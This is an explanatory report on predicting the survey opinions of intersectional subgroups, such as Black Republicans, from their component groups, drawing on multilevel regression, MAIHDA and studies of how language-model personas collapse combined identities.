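# Predicting the opinions of unseen intersectional subgroups from the reasons of their component groups

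## The prediction problem and why it arises

The Pew Research Center regularly surveys a standing group of US adults called the American Trends Panel. Each round of questions, called a wave, gets answers from 2,500 to 10,000 people. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) puts the number of Black Republicans among them at roughly thirty, which is too few to measure their opinions precisely. If half of the thirty favour a policy, the usual margin of error is about 18 percentage points in each direction, so the true figure could be a third or two thirds. The same wave gives far more precise estimates for Republicans as a whole and for Black Americans as a whole.

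The prediction problem arises when someone knows what two large groups think, and perhaps why, and wants to predict what the people who belong to both think without having seen their answers. Republicans and Black Americans are here the component groups, each defined by one attribute. Black Republicans are an intersectional subgroup, which is a group of people who share two or more given attributes.

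Bigger surveys are of limited help because the number of possible combinations multiplies with each added attribute. Rennard and Xypolopoulos sort Pew's respondents by age (4 values), gender (2), race (6), income (5), party (3), religion (5) and education (6). This gives a manageable 31 single groups, but also 405 pairs, 2,885 triples and 4 × 2 × 6 × 5 × 3 × 5 × 6 = 21,600 complete profiles. The largest wave they use has 10,221 respondents, fewer than one for every two profiles, and since people cluster in the common profiles, most of the others must be empty. Adding one more attribute with four values would raise the number of complete profiles to 86,400.

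### Simulated respondents

Language models seem to offer a way around the shortage. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) gave OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 thousands of short backstories based on real survey respondents. They called the output "silicon samples" and proposed the method for both single groups and intersections such as female Republicans. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared the opinions of nine models with those of 60 US demographic groups on 1,498 Pew questions. They found that telling a model which group to imitate usually made its answers more like that group's, but only modestly.

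The evidence has stayed mixed since. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies in which some outcomes match human data and others show distorted groups. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that samples from GPT-5.4, a newer model, still diverge meaningfully from human ones.

Most of this work relies on persona prompting, or asking a language model to answer as a person or group with stated attributes. Santurkar and colleagues tried three wordings: one presents the attribute as the answer to an earlier survey question, one states it in a line of autobiography, and one tells the model to pretend to be, for example, a Democrat.

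Researchers also differ in how they get a response distribution, the share of a group that chooses each answer to a survey question, from the model's output. They can read the probability that the model assigns to each answer, run the persona many times and count the answers, or ask the model how 1,000 such people would divide. These methods can give very different results. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a case in which a model gave the same answer on all 200 separate calls, yet produced the correct 70–30 split when asked to describe the whole distribution.

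### How far apart two groups are

Comparing a prediction with reality takes a measure of distance between distributions. Rennard and Xypolopoulos use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

One of their examples is a question about worry over paying bills.

| | A lot | A little | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 34% | 40% | 26% |
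| Earning $100,000 or more | 12% | 43% | 45% |
| Absolute difference | 22 | 3 | 19 |

The differences add up to 44 points. Each person who switches would be counted twice, once in the answer they leave and once in the answer they join, so the total is halved to 22, or 0.22 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). This means 22 percent of the high earners would have to change their answer for the two rows to match.

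Total variation distance ignores the order of the answers, so Santurkar and colleagues prefer the Wasserstein distance, which counts how many steps along the scale the predicted answers must be moved to match the real ones. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-step scale, a model that predicts "a fair amount" for everyone and a model that predicts "not at all" for everyone both have a total variation distance of 1, the worst possible. Their Wasserstein distances are one step and three steps.

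Small subgroups also add sampling error, whichever measure one picks. If Black Republicans as a whole split evenly on a yes-or-no question, a random sample of thirty will typically miss the even split by about 7 percentage points, so even a perfect prediction would show an average error of about 0.07. This is the noise floor, the error that remains only because the real subgroup had few respondents.

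Simulated groups go wrong in several known ways. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that simulations lose variation within groups and stereotype under-represented ones. In variance compression, simulated answers differ less from one another than real people's answers do. A caricature is a simulation that exaggerates what people think is typical of a group and loses the differences among its members. Another fault, collapse, is specific to intersections. The model answers for a combination of identities as if the prompt had named only one of them. Rennard and Xypolopoulos find collapse in all eight models they test.

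### What "unseen" can mean

Papers in this field often claim success on unseen groups, and the word covers at least three situations.

Sometimes the training data contain no answers from people with a given attribute. To predict that group's answers, the model has to rely on what it learned from ordinary text or from similar groups in the training data. Suh and colleagues, who train models directly on survey results, report that the gains from this training carry over to subpopulations absent from the training set.

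Other work uses the word for combinations whose attributes each appear in the training data, but never together. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation*. They train a small add-on to a language model for each attribute value and sum the add-ons that a profile calls for. With the seven attributes above, that would take 31 add-ons and one shared module, while training a separate add-on for every complete profile would take 21,600. Using fewer add-ons works only if what the model learned about each attribute still holds when the attributes are combined. A held-out combination is one that researchers exclude from training while keeping each of its attributes in, and it is the case that matches the prediction problem.

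A subgroup's opinion may also be missing because nobody asked it the question. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023) separates answers that individual respondents left out, questions that a survey asked in other years, and questions that it never asked, and reports a large accuracy gap between the last two. An unasked question is easy to confuse with a held-out combination. If a model is given Black Republicans' opinions on taxes and has to predict their opinions on policing, it can use the subgroup's own answers about taxes without combining information from the component groups. A test of the prediction problem must therefore withhold all of the subgroup's answers.

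Even then, a commercial language model's training data probably includes a fair amount of text by and about Black Republicans, but it is unlikely to include the table of their survey answers. Rennard and Xypolopoulos point out that the public dataset of Santurkar and colleagues gives distributions for single attributes, and that public text contains no intersectional tables of the same kind.

### Matching frequencies and modelling reasons

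In this report, a reason is a consideration on which a person bases an opinion. The person may state the reason, or a researcher may infer it. To see why reasons might matter, suppose that 55 percent of the population favours school vouchers (public money that parents can spend on private schools), including 70 percent of Republicans and 50 percent of Black Americans.

One model uses frequency matching, which reproduces how often each group gives each answer but does not account for why. Predicting the answer of Black Republicans then requires a rule for combining the figures for the two component groups. The simplest is the additive rule, which adds each component group's difference from the population to the population figure. The population figure here is 55 percent, Republicans are 15 points above it, and Black Americans are 5 points below it, so the prediction for Black Republicans is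 55 + 15 − 5 = 65 percent.

Another model uses reason modelling, which predicts answers from the reasons that produce them. Perhaps Republican supporters of vouchers mostly want less government in education, while Black supporters mostly want a way out of bad local schools and Black opponents mostly fear that vouchers will drain money from public schools. Someone who wants less government and has a bad local school has two separate reasons to support vouchers, and may worry less about public schools losing money. The model might therefore predict 80 percent support.

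Both models can fit both component groups exactly. If Black Republicans make up 3 percent of Republicans and 10 percent of Black Americans, raising the estimate of their support from 65 to 80 percent shifts the Republican total by less than half a point and the Black American total by one and a half points. Slightly different estimates for everyone else can offset these shifts. Data on the component groups therefore can't distinguish the models, and a survey has to ask Black Republicans themselves. If 65 percent of them favour vouchers, the additive rule was right. If 80 percent do, there is an interaction of 15 points, which is the difference between the subgroup's actual answers and what the additive rule predicts.

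The reason model may still predict less accurately than the cruder additive model. It may include the wrong reasons or weigh them badly, and if the opinions of real subgroups can mostly be predicted by adding the effects of their component groups, the additive model will be more accurate.

### Plural values

The problem has drawn attention partly because of a debate about whose values AI systems should reflect. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, argue that systems should be able to represent many human perspectives, and set out different things this could mean. A model is distributionally pluralistic if it is as likely to give each answer as some reference population is. It is steerably pluralistic if it responds faithfully when someone specifies an attribute or perspective. (They also describe a model that lays out the whole range of reasonable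 answers, which has less to do with intersections.)

Testing distributional pluralism on a whole population hardly penalises mistakes about small subgroups. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an extreme case in which two groups of equal size choose option A at rates of 80 and 20 percent, and a model swaps the two rates. The overall rate is still 50 percent, so the total variation distance for the population is zero, although it is 0.6 for each group.

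Building a population from its subgroups also requires knowing how common each combination of attributes is. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) describes a method that approximates the share of each combination by multiplying the shares of the separate attributes, and notes that the product does not give the exact prevalence. The error is large for some pairs. Rennard and Xypolopoulos divide the real share of a combination by the share expected if the attributes were independent, and the ratio is as low as 0.14 for unusual profiles such as Republican atheists and Black Republicans.

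In steerable pluralism, the subgroup is the whole target, so a model's accuracy about the nation doesn't help someone who asks it for the view of Black Republicans. Sorensen and colleagues allow steering by a set of attributes and say that evaluation may need to consider them in conjunction. They count a response as faithful if it is consistent with the attribute or follows from it, and "follows from" seems to require more than the right frequencies. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) makes the same distinction between adopting a policy and mimicking its outputs. In one domain of organisational decisions, it found that models with similar output accuracy differed widely in how well their decision process matched the target organisation's. However, those organisations had policies, and a demographic group has no policy because its members disagree. A faithful answer for a group arguably has to be a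 distribution too, and Wu and Bodhwani warn that data on finer groups may come from far fewer respondents, which leaves the target uncertain.

### Crenshaw's intersectionality and the statistician's

The word "intersectional" comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who was writing about discrimination law rather than predicting opinions. *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) examined how US courts treated Black women who sued their employers. In *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, five Black women challenged a seniority system. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a layoff by seniority. The court would not let them combine race and sex in one claim. General Motors had long employed white women, so the court saw no sex discrimination, and it recommended merging the race claim with another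 lawsuit. It also worried that new protected classes would multiply by "permutation and combination", the same arithmetic that produces the 21,600 profiles.

*Moore v Hughes Helicopters* is even closer to the survey problem. The court did not allow the plaintiff to represent all women or all Black employees, so she could use only statistics on Black women, and that sample was too small to prove anything. Pollsters get small subgroups through sampling, but in Crenshaw's account the courts' own categories made this group small, which was part of the harm to the plaintiff.

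Crenshaw writes that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism", which can be read as a forecast of statistical interaction. To audit language models, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) adopt a similar reading in *LLM GerryMandering*. They call a subgroup intersectional when it departs from the additive prediction, and they label this a working definition, not the theory's own. The definition is stricter than it may seem, because a subgroup can lie farther from a reference person than either component group does and still not qualify. In their illustration, a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety than the reference person, and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. A Muslim woman with both shifts lies 5 points from the reference, by Pythagoras, but there is no interaction because the two shifts have only added.

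Crenshaw's position allows for that outcome. She writes that Black women sometimes experience discrimination much as white women do and sometimes much as Black men do, that they often experience the combined effects of both, and that they sometimes experience discrimination specifically as Black women. Her argument is about how institutions and movements treat people, and what that treatment is like, so Rennard and Xypolopoulos say that their additive benchmark for survey answers neither captures nor contradicts her account. Two groups can be treated quite differently at work and still give the same share of each answer to a closed question about satisfaction there, and the additive rule would not detect the difference in treatment.

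## Estimating a subgroup from the answers of its component groups

The answers of two component groups limit what the people who belong to both can have answered, but usually not by much. Call one component group A, and suppose that a share s of its members also belong to group B. If a share p of A says yes to some question, the yes-share in the intersection lies between

max(0, (p − (1 − s)) / s) and min(1, p / s).

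The upper limit comes from assigning as many of A's yes answers as possible to the intersection. The lower limit comes from assigning as many as possible to the rest of A and only the remainder to the intersection.

Suppose 69 percent of group A answers yes. If the intersection makes up 10 percent of A, anywhere from 0 to 100 percent of its members could have answered yes, because the other 90 percent of A could account for all of the yes answers or for only 59 of the 69 points. If the intersection makes up 60 percent of A, the other members can account for at most 40 of the 69 points. At least 29 points must then come from the intersection, so between about 48 percent (29/60) and 100 percent of its members answered yes.

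Group B sets limits too. If 39 percent of B says yes and the intersection also makes up 60 percent of B, the intersection's yes-share can't exceed 39/60, or 65 percent. Together the two groups narrow the range to 48–65 percent, but few intersections make up so much of both groups. In the voucher example, where Black Republicans were 3 percent of Republicans and 10 percent of Black Americans, the limits don't rule out any value. A single estimate requires an assumption about how the attributes combine.

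### Adding and multiplying

The example used from here on is made up. In it, 50 percent of the whole population say yes, compared with 69 percent of group A and 39 percent of group B. A is 19 points above the population and B is 11 points below it, so the additive rule predicts 50 + 19 − 11 = 58 percent for people in both groups.

The product rule multiplies the two groups' odds (the yes-share divided by the no-share) and divides the result by the population's odds. A's odds are 69/31 = 2.23, B's are 39/61 = 0.64, and the population's are 1. The subgroup's estimated odds are therefore 1.42, a yes-share of 1.42/2.42, or about 59 percent.

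The product rule follows from Bayes' theorem, which gives the odds of a yes among people in both groups as

odds(yes | A and B) = odds(yes) × P(A and B | yes) / P(A and B | no).

Now assume that the attributes are independent given the answer. Among people who say yes, belonging to A makes nobody more or less likely to belong to B, and the same holds among people who say no. The fraction then splits into one part for each group:

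P(A | yes) / P(A | no) × P(B | yes) / P(B | no).

Bayes' theorem for A alone shows that P(A | yes) / P(A | no) equals odds(yes | A) / odds(yes), and likewise for B. Putting both into the first formula leaves

odds(yes | A and B) = odds(yes | A) × odds(yes | B) / odds(yes).

Cao and colleagues justify summing the add-ons in their system, PARADE, with the version of this rule that covers questions with any number of answers.

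The product rule can be exact even when its independence assumption fails, as it seems to for Black Republicans, who are much rarer than they would be if race and party were unrelated. Suppose that a combination is only a quarter as common as independence would imply, both among people who say yes and among people who say no. The two factors cancel, so the rule is exact. The rule fails when the factors differ. If they are 0.28 among those who say yes and 0.20 among those who say no, the true odds of a yes are 1.4 times the predicted odds, and 67 percent of the constructed subgroup says yes instead of the predicted 59 percent. The component groups' answers are not enough to determine whether the factors differ.

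The two rules nearly agree in the middle of the scale and come apart near its ends:

| Population | Group A | Group B | Additive rule | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 39% | 58% | 59% |
| 50% | 90% | 80% | 120% | 97% |
| 10% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 36% |
| 10% | 3% | 2% | −5% | 0.6% |

Adding the differences can push the additive rule's estimate below 0 or above 100 percent. The product rule avoids this because odds are never negative and any odds convert back to a share between 0 and 100 percent.

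The size of an interaction therefore also depends on the rule that defines it. If 36 percent of the subgroup in the third row actually say yes, the interaction is 6 points by the additive rule and zero by the product rule. This matters in practice because logistic regression, the standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes, adds effects on the log-odds scale, which is the same as multiplying odds. Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024), in *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA)*, therefore convert the results back to probabilities. They compute each subgroup's predicted probability with and without the interaction and report the difference.

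### Counting the same difference twice

Both rules also have a weakness when the component groups overlap heavily. Suppose an opinion depends only on whether a person belongs to A, and 70 percent of people in A say yes, compared with 40 percent of people outside it. A and B each contain half the population, and 80 percent of B's members are also in A. Then 55 percent of the population say yes, compared with 64 percent of B. B's figure is higher only because so many of its members belong to A.

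The additive rule counts this difference twice. It predicts 55 + 15 + 9 = 79 percent for people in both groups, but the true figure is 70 percent. The product rule is only slightly closer, predicting 77 percent.

A regression avoids the error by comparing people who differ in one attribute but share the other. Among people outside A, those in B and those outside B are both at 40 percent, so B has no effect of its own. People in A but not in B are at 70 percent. The prediction for the intersection is then 70 + 40 − 40 = 70 percent, which is correct. This method needs no answers from the intersection, but it does need data that record both attributes for every respondent, which two published group totals do not provide.

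Statisticians call such adjusted differences main effects. "Additive" can mean two things: Rennard and Xypolopoulos add each group's raw difference from the population, while Evans and colleagues add main effects. The two methods give the same prediction only in special cases, such as when the attributes are unrelated and their effects don't interact.

### Borrowing strength from other subgroups

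In practice a survey often has a few respondents from the intersection. Thirty people are too few to trust completely, but ignoring them would waste the only direct evidence there is. Multilevel regression is a compromise between their answers and the main-effects prediction. For each cell, meaning the people who share every attribute in the model, it computes

estimate = w × (the cell's own answers) + (1 − w) × (main-effects prediction), where w = t² / (t² + v/n).

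Here n is the number of respondents in the cell, v is the variance of individual answers within it, and t is the standard deviation of the interactions across all cells, which is roughly how far a typical cell is from its main-effects prediction. Evans and colleagues give a weight of the same form and call it the reliability of the cell's average.

On an evenly split yes-or-no question, individual answers have a standard deviation of 50 points, so v is 50², or 2,500. With thirty respondents, v/n is about 83. If t is 5 points, w is 25/(25 + 83), or about 0.23, so the cell's own answers get less than a quarter of the weight. If the main-effects prediction is 58 percent and 80 percent of the thirty respondents say yes, the model's estimate is about 63 percent. If 80 percent of 300 respondents said yes, w would be 0.75 and the estimate about 75 percent.

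An unseen cell has n = 0, so w = 0 and the estimate is the main-effects prediction. If interactions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, the true value will lie within about 10 points of the prediction in 95 percent of cases, assuming the main effects are exactly right.

The estimates for small cells depend on what the model pulls them towards. A simpler version without main effects pulls every cell towards one overall average, which would be near 50 percent in the constructed example. Evans and colleagues prefer to pull each cell towards its main-effects prediction because that is probably closer to the truth, but they note that simulations have not yet tested this rigorously.

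They also point out that if the smallest cells all belong to one minority, the model will pull that minority's estimates toward the average more than everyone else's. A minority with unusual opinions could then look more typical than it is because the survey reached few of its members.

### Interactions from related cells

A model can sometimes use interactions as well as main effects to estimate an unseen cell. Suppose a survey reached no Black Republican women over 65 in the Midwest, but did reach some in the South and some younger ones in the Midwest. A model with a term for being both Black and Republican can estimate that term from these respondents and apply it to the missing cell. If the survey reached no Black Republicans at all, the model has no data on the interaction, so its best estimate is zero.

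When many cells are empty, a model's estimates depend heavily on its prior, the starting assumption about how large each interaction is likely to be. *Survey Statistics* (2026) discusses a 2020 simulation study that compared a prior treating the interactions as independent with one that took account of their hierarchy, in which an interaction of three attributes contains several interactions of two. The hierarchical prior did better when many cells were empty. Related work cited there found that it also helps to use the order of categories such as age groups, so that data on people in their forties influence the estimate for people in their fifties more than the estimate for people in their seventies.

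The researcher still has to choose which interactions the model may contain. Goplerud (2024), in *Re-Evaluating Machine Learning for MRP Given the Comparable Performance of (Deep) Hierarchical Models*, argues that this choice distorted earlier comparisons with machine learning methods, which can find interactions without the researcher specifying them. Several papers had reported that machine learning was substantially better, but they often compared it with multilevel models that left out possibly important interactions. When Goplerud included these interactions, the multilevel models nearly matched or outperformed machine learning. Goplerud sees the need to choose as both a strength and a weakness, because the researcher can use expert knowledge but may omit an interaction that matters.

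### What poststratification adds

Multilevel regression gives an estimate for each cell. Poststratification combines the cells into larger groups by weighting each by its real share of the population. Pollsters often use the two steps together and call the combination MRP.

Poststratification doesn't change the estimate for a single cell, so it is useful for an intersectional subgroup only if the subgroup consists of several cells. Suppose the model estimates that 66 percent of Black Republicans under 50 and 54 percent of those over 50 would answer yes, and the survey reached equal numbers of both. The plain average is 60 percent. If 70 percent of Black Republicans are over 50, the estimate should be 0.3 × 66 + 0.7 × 54, or about 58 percent.

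Raking, an older way to correct a sample, reweights the respondents until the sample matches the population on each attribute in turn. *MrPlew* (2026) describes MRP as a smoothed version of raking. Raking on many attributes can overfit to accidents of the sample, so in practice pollsters may use fewer attributes. Multilevel regression lets them keep more predictors and interactions because it smooths noisy estimates. Because of this smoothing, MRP sometimes matches the sample to the population less closely than raking does. In the 2020 simulation study that *Survey Statistics* discusses, MRP was more accurate than any weighting method tested in a setting without very many empty cells.

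Poststratification requires a count of the people in each cell. The US census records age and race but not party, so it contains no count of Black Republicans over 50. Researchers have to estimate such counts from other surveys or assume them. *Bounding MrP* (2026) addresses estimating opinion below the national level when detailed census data are missing.

### Interactions in voting

Whether any of these methods can predict an unseen subgroup depends on how large real interactions are. In *Deep Interactions with MRP*, Ghitza and Gelman (2013) estimated turnout and vote choice in the 2004 and 2008 US presidential elections for small groups defined by several demographic and geographic characteristics. Their model extended earlier versions of MRP by allowing nonlinear effects and interactions among more attributes. Goplerud credits the added interactions with revealing considerably subtler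 patterns than traditional methods could.

Some of the detail may be less reliable than the broad pattern. FORRT's *Deep Interactions with MRP* entry in an online atlas of replications lists one replication attempt, a preregistered analysis of the 2008 election by Lei and colleagues (2017), with a mixed outcome. The new graphs showed the same general relation between income and voting but differed in particular states.

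Trangucci, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *Voting patterns in 2016*, applied MRP to YouGov polls taken before the 2012 and 2016 elections. They found that the gender gap in 2016 grew with age, and that in most states it was larger among voters with low or high levels of education than among those in between. A model with only main effects would miss these interactions and estimate the same gender gap at every age and level of education.

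The error of a model with only main effects depends on how much the gap varies. If the gender gap is 4 points among the young and 16 points among the old, and the groups are of equal size, the model predicts a gap of 10 points at both ages. Its estimates for young men, young women, old men and old women are then each off by only 3 points, even though the gap among the old is four times the gap among the young. An interaction can therefore be important to someone studying gender and still make little difference to a prediction for a subgroup.

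### How much of the variation is additive

Researchers in public health have measured the overall size of interactions with MAIHDA, the method in the tutorial by Evans and colleagues. The initials stand for multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy. It sorts people into strata, which are the cells of a multilevel regression under another name, and fits two models. One contains no main effects, and its between-stratum variance measures how much the strata differ in total. The other includes the main effects, so whatever variance remains between strata comes from interactions. The proportional change in variance is

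PCV = (variance before − variance after) / variance before.

A PCV of 90 percent means that main effects account for 90 percent of the variance between strata.

The tutorial's example has 384 strata, so a conventional regression with every possible interaction would need 384 coefficients. MAIHDA uses 13, plus a single variance for all the interactions. Evans and colleagues simulated the data, so the example's PCVs of 91 and 92 percent are not findings about real people.

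Studies of real people have also found that main effects dominate. Hernández-Yumar, Wemrell and colleagues (2018), in *Socioeconomic differences in body mass index in Spain*, found that main effects explained 86 percent of the variance between strata and interactions 14 percent. Few strata had a statistically significant interaction, although one stratum's was relatively large. A Dutch study, *Intersectional inequalities in mental health by education, income, gender, and age before and during the COVID-19 pandemic in the Netherlands*, sorted participants into 53 strata. In the 2014 data, differences between strata made up 5.0 percent of the total variance in mental health, but only 0.1 percent after main effects were added to the model, a PCV of about 98 percent.

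These percentages make interactions look smaller than they are, because variance is measured in squared units. In the Spanish study, the between-stratum variance fell from 2.55 to 0.35, which corresponds to standard deviations of 1.6 and 0.6 points of body mass index. A typical interaction was therefore more than a third as large as a typical difference between strata. Suppose that subgroups' opinions on some question differ with a standard deviation of 15 points. If interactions made up 14 percent of the variance, their standard deviation would be about 5.6 points, and at 2 percent it would be about 2.1 points. The 5 points assumed for t above is close to the larger figure.

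A high PCV can also hide exceptions. Evans and colleagues imagine 384 strata, of which 383 fit the additive pattern and one departs from it strongly. The exception would barely change the PCV. They add that the model may miss real interactions if the strata are too small, which is a concern for the Dutch study because 13 of its 53 strata had fewer than ten participants.

Findings about body mass and mental health also may not apply to opinions. People can change their political views to match those of others in their party, but their weight may not change in a similar way. The closest evidence on opinions comes from Rennard and Xypolopoulos, who report that subgroups in Pew's surveys are nearly additive too. They consider this compatible with the voting research, since deep interactions could help predict individuals even when the overall answers of subgroups are nearly additive.

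### The bar for a language model

If real interactions are small, an additive prediction is a strong baseline that a language model should have to beat. No study since 2024 seems to have directly compared MRP with a language model on subgroups withheld from both. The closest work may be *AI-Augmented Surveys*, whose system is built a little like MRP. A language model converts the text of each question into numbers, a smaller network combines them with what it has learned about each respondent and year, and survey weights turn the individual predictions into a population estimate. But the system learns about respondents from their answers to other questions, and a test on unseen subgroups must withhold those answers.

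Even a direct comparison would need far more than thirty respondents per subgroup. Suppose again that interactions have a standard deviation of 5 points and that main effects are known exactly. A language model that captured only the main effects would then miss the true figure by about 4 points on average. With thirty respondents in the real subgroup, sampling error would raise its measured error to about 8.3 points. A model that also captured every interaction would still show an error of about 7.3 points, only 1 point better. With 300 respondents, the errors would be about 4.6 and 2.3 points, and the difference would be much easier to see.

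## Combining identities in real people and in prompted models

Researchers who compare language models with survey respondents usually test one attribute at a time because human data on combinations are sparse. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models simulate human behaviour, tests only single attributes for this reason, although it notes that faults in simulation often appear at intersections.

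Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested the small groups anyway and measured the noise. They used 15 Pew survey waves from 2017 to 2021, each with 67 to 128 closed questions on subjects such as crime, religion, the economy and artificial intelligence. They accessed the individual answers through the dataset of Santurkar and colleagues and computed the real response distribution of every group defined by one, two or three attributes that had at least 20 respondents. These were the component groups, pairs such as Black Republicans, and 1,355 triples.

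They then asked eight language models how 1,000 hypothetical people with each profile would divide among the answers to each question. The models ranged from Mistral-7B, a small open model, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, both released in 2026. The prompts contained no survey results, so each model had to estimate the component groups' opinions as well as combine them. This is harder than the prediction problem, which takes those opinions as given.

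### Noise in the human data

Rennard and Xypolopoulos measured the noise floor by randomly splitting each real group of at least 40 people into two halves and computing the total variation distance between the halves' answers. Both halves come from the same group, so any difference is due to chance. The average distance was 0.079 for component groups, 0.120 for pairs and 0.147 for triples. The distance rises because groups with more attributes have fewer members.

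These figures are about twice the error that a perfect prediction would show. In the earlier example, a sample of thirty Black Republicans typically missed an even split by about 7 points. A half-sample of fifteen will typically miss it by √2 times as much. The difference between two such halves is typically √2 times larger again, or about 15 points. By the same reasoning, a perfect prediction for the pairs in the study would show an average error of about 0.06, half of 0.120.

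There is also a formula for the expected error of a perfect prediction, which works for groups too small to split:

expected error ≈ ½ × √(2 / (πn)) × Σ √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

Here n is the number of respondents and pᵢ is the true share that chooses answer i. The formula gives 0.15 for 20 people spread evenly over four answers and 0.07 for 100 people. The distances between real halves were within 2 percent of what the formula implies.

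### How real people's identities combine

Rennard and Xypolopoulos write each group's difference from the population as a list with one number per answer. Under the additive rule, the list for a pair is the sum of the lists for its two component groups. To test this, they looked for the weights α and β that make

α × (difference of group A) + β × (difference of group B)

fit the pair's real difference as closely as possible. Perfect additivity would give weights of 1 and 1. If only one attribute mattered, the weights would be 1 and 0. Across real pairs with at least 100 respondents, the median weights were 0.95 and 0.95.

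A median can hide a lot of variation, so they also tested the additive rule separately for each pair and question. Each test compares the direction of the pair's real difference with that of the sum and that of each component group's difference. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites. The sum was closer to the real difference than both component groups were in 44.4 percent of 236,752 tests.

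This comparison favours the single attribute, because the sum must beat both A alone and B alone to win. If A and B shift opinion in nearly the same direction, so does their sum, and sampling noise largely determines which prediction wins. Rennard and Xypolopoulos therefore constructed artificial pairs whose true answers were exactly additive, drew as many random respondents from each as the real pair had, and repeated the comparison. The additive rule won only 49.3 percent of the time, so its 44.4 percent on the real pairs is close to the best it could have done.

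They attribute the remaining gap to noise, but small real interactions may explain part of it. The artificial pairs also contain sampling noise, and the gap is still almost 5 points (47.8 against 52.5 percent) for pairs with at least 200 respondents.

### Additive and still more distinctive

Real groups also become more distinctive as attributes accumulate. After correction for noise, the average squared distance from the population was 0.0082 for component groups, 0.0147 for pairs and 0.0204 for triples, so the figure for triples was 2.5 times that for component groups. Simple addition can produce the same growth without the combination of identities creating anything new, as in this made-up example with three possible answers.

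| Difference from the population, in points | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | +10 | −5 | −5 | 150 |
| Group B | 0 | +10 | −10 | 200 |
| Both, by the additive rule | +10 | +5 | −15 | 350 |

People in both groups are farther from the population than people in either one, even without an interaction, because the two differences are at right angles and their squared distances add. Three equally strong attributes at right angles would triple the squared distance, and the actual increase was slightly smaller. The ordinary distance grows only about 1.6-fold from one attribute to three.

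Individual pairs can show the opposite pattern. In the previous section's constructed example, group A was 19 points above the population and group B was 11 points below it, so the additive prediction for people in both groups was only 8 points above, closer to the population than either group.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos also compared the real squared distance of pairs with the one predicted by adding the two groups' separate differences. The real distance was smaller by 0.0008, about 5 percent of the average for pairs. On average, then, belonging to both groups did not move people's answers farther than the two differences combined would.

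### Using a model's errors as tracers

Rennard and Xypolopoulos examine a model's errors to tell whether both race and party influenced its answer for Black Republicans, because the answer alone does not show this. The error for each component group is the simulated distribution minus the real one. The model's answer for Black Republicans should contain the errors for both groups if it combines race and party, but only the error for Republicans if it uses party alone.

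The expected error follows from the additive rule. Suppose that real people and the model both follow it:

real(AB) = real(A) + real(B) − real(population)

simulated(AB) = simulated(A) + simulated(B) − simulated(population)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

error(AB) = error(A) + error(B) − error(population).

The main version of the test leaves out the last term. It compares the pair's error with error(A) + error(B) and with each single error, and again picks the one closest in direction. In the next example, also made up, the model's error for Black Republicans closely resembles its error for Republicans.

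| Error in points | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Similarity to the pair's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | +10 | −10 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Black Americans | 0 | +8 | −8 | −0.41 |
| Sum of the two | +10 | −2 | −8 | 0.73 |
| Black Republicans | +9 | −8 | −1 | |

The single attribute wins here, which counts as collapse. The single attribute won in 78.4 percent of cases for GPT-4o-mini, the older and cheaper OpenAI model used for most of the detailed analyses, and in between 75.3 and 81.2 percent for the other seven models.

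### Calibrating the contest

These percentages are hard to interpret on their own because the comparisons are close. A model makes similar mistakes for everybody, so even the error for a randomly chosen, unrelated attribute has a median similarity of 0.84 to the pair's error. The median is 0.94 for the sum and 0.96 for the better single attribute, and in about a third of the comparisons their similarities differ by less than 0.01.

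To find out what percentage to expect, Rennard and Xypolopoulos built two sets of synthetic pairs from GPT-4o-mini's real errors for component groups. In one set, the pair's error was the sum of the two errors. In the other, it was only the larger of the two. They added noise to both sets, using the differences they had observed when they ran the same prompts several times. The single attribute won 40.3 percent of contests in the additive set and 84.3 percent in the collapsed set. GPT-4o-mini's real result can then be placed between them:

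(78.4 − 40.3) / (84.3 − 40.3) = 0.87

On this collapse index, 0 means the model adds the attributes and 1 means one of them takes over completely. The table gives the index for each model, calibrated with that model's own noise. This calibration changes GPT-4o-mini's value slightly, to 0.86.

| Model | Pairs: one attribute wins | Collapse index | Triples: sum of all three wins |
|---|---|---|---|
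| GPT-5.5 (two waves) | 79.1% | 0.90 | 8.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (two waves) | 77.8% | 0.83 | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | 77.6% | 0.86 | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.9% | 0.85 | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.4% | 0.86 | 7.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 81.2% | 0.90 | 8.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 75.3% | 0.84 | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | 0.95 | 10.0% |

With three attributes, the candidate matches are the three single errors, the three pair errors and the full sum. The full sum would be the best match 67.2 percent of the time if a model were perfectly additive and 6.6 percent if it collapsed completely. The actual shares were 8 to 10 percent, near the bottom of that range. In most cases one of the pair errors was the best match, so a simulated person with three attributes usually behaves like someone with one or two.

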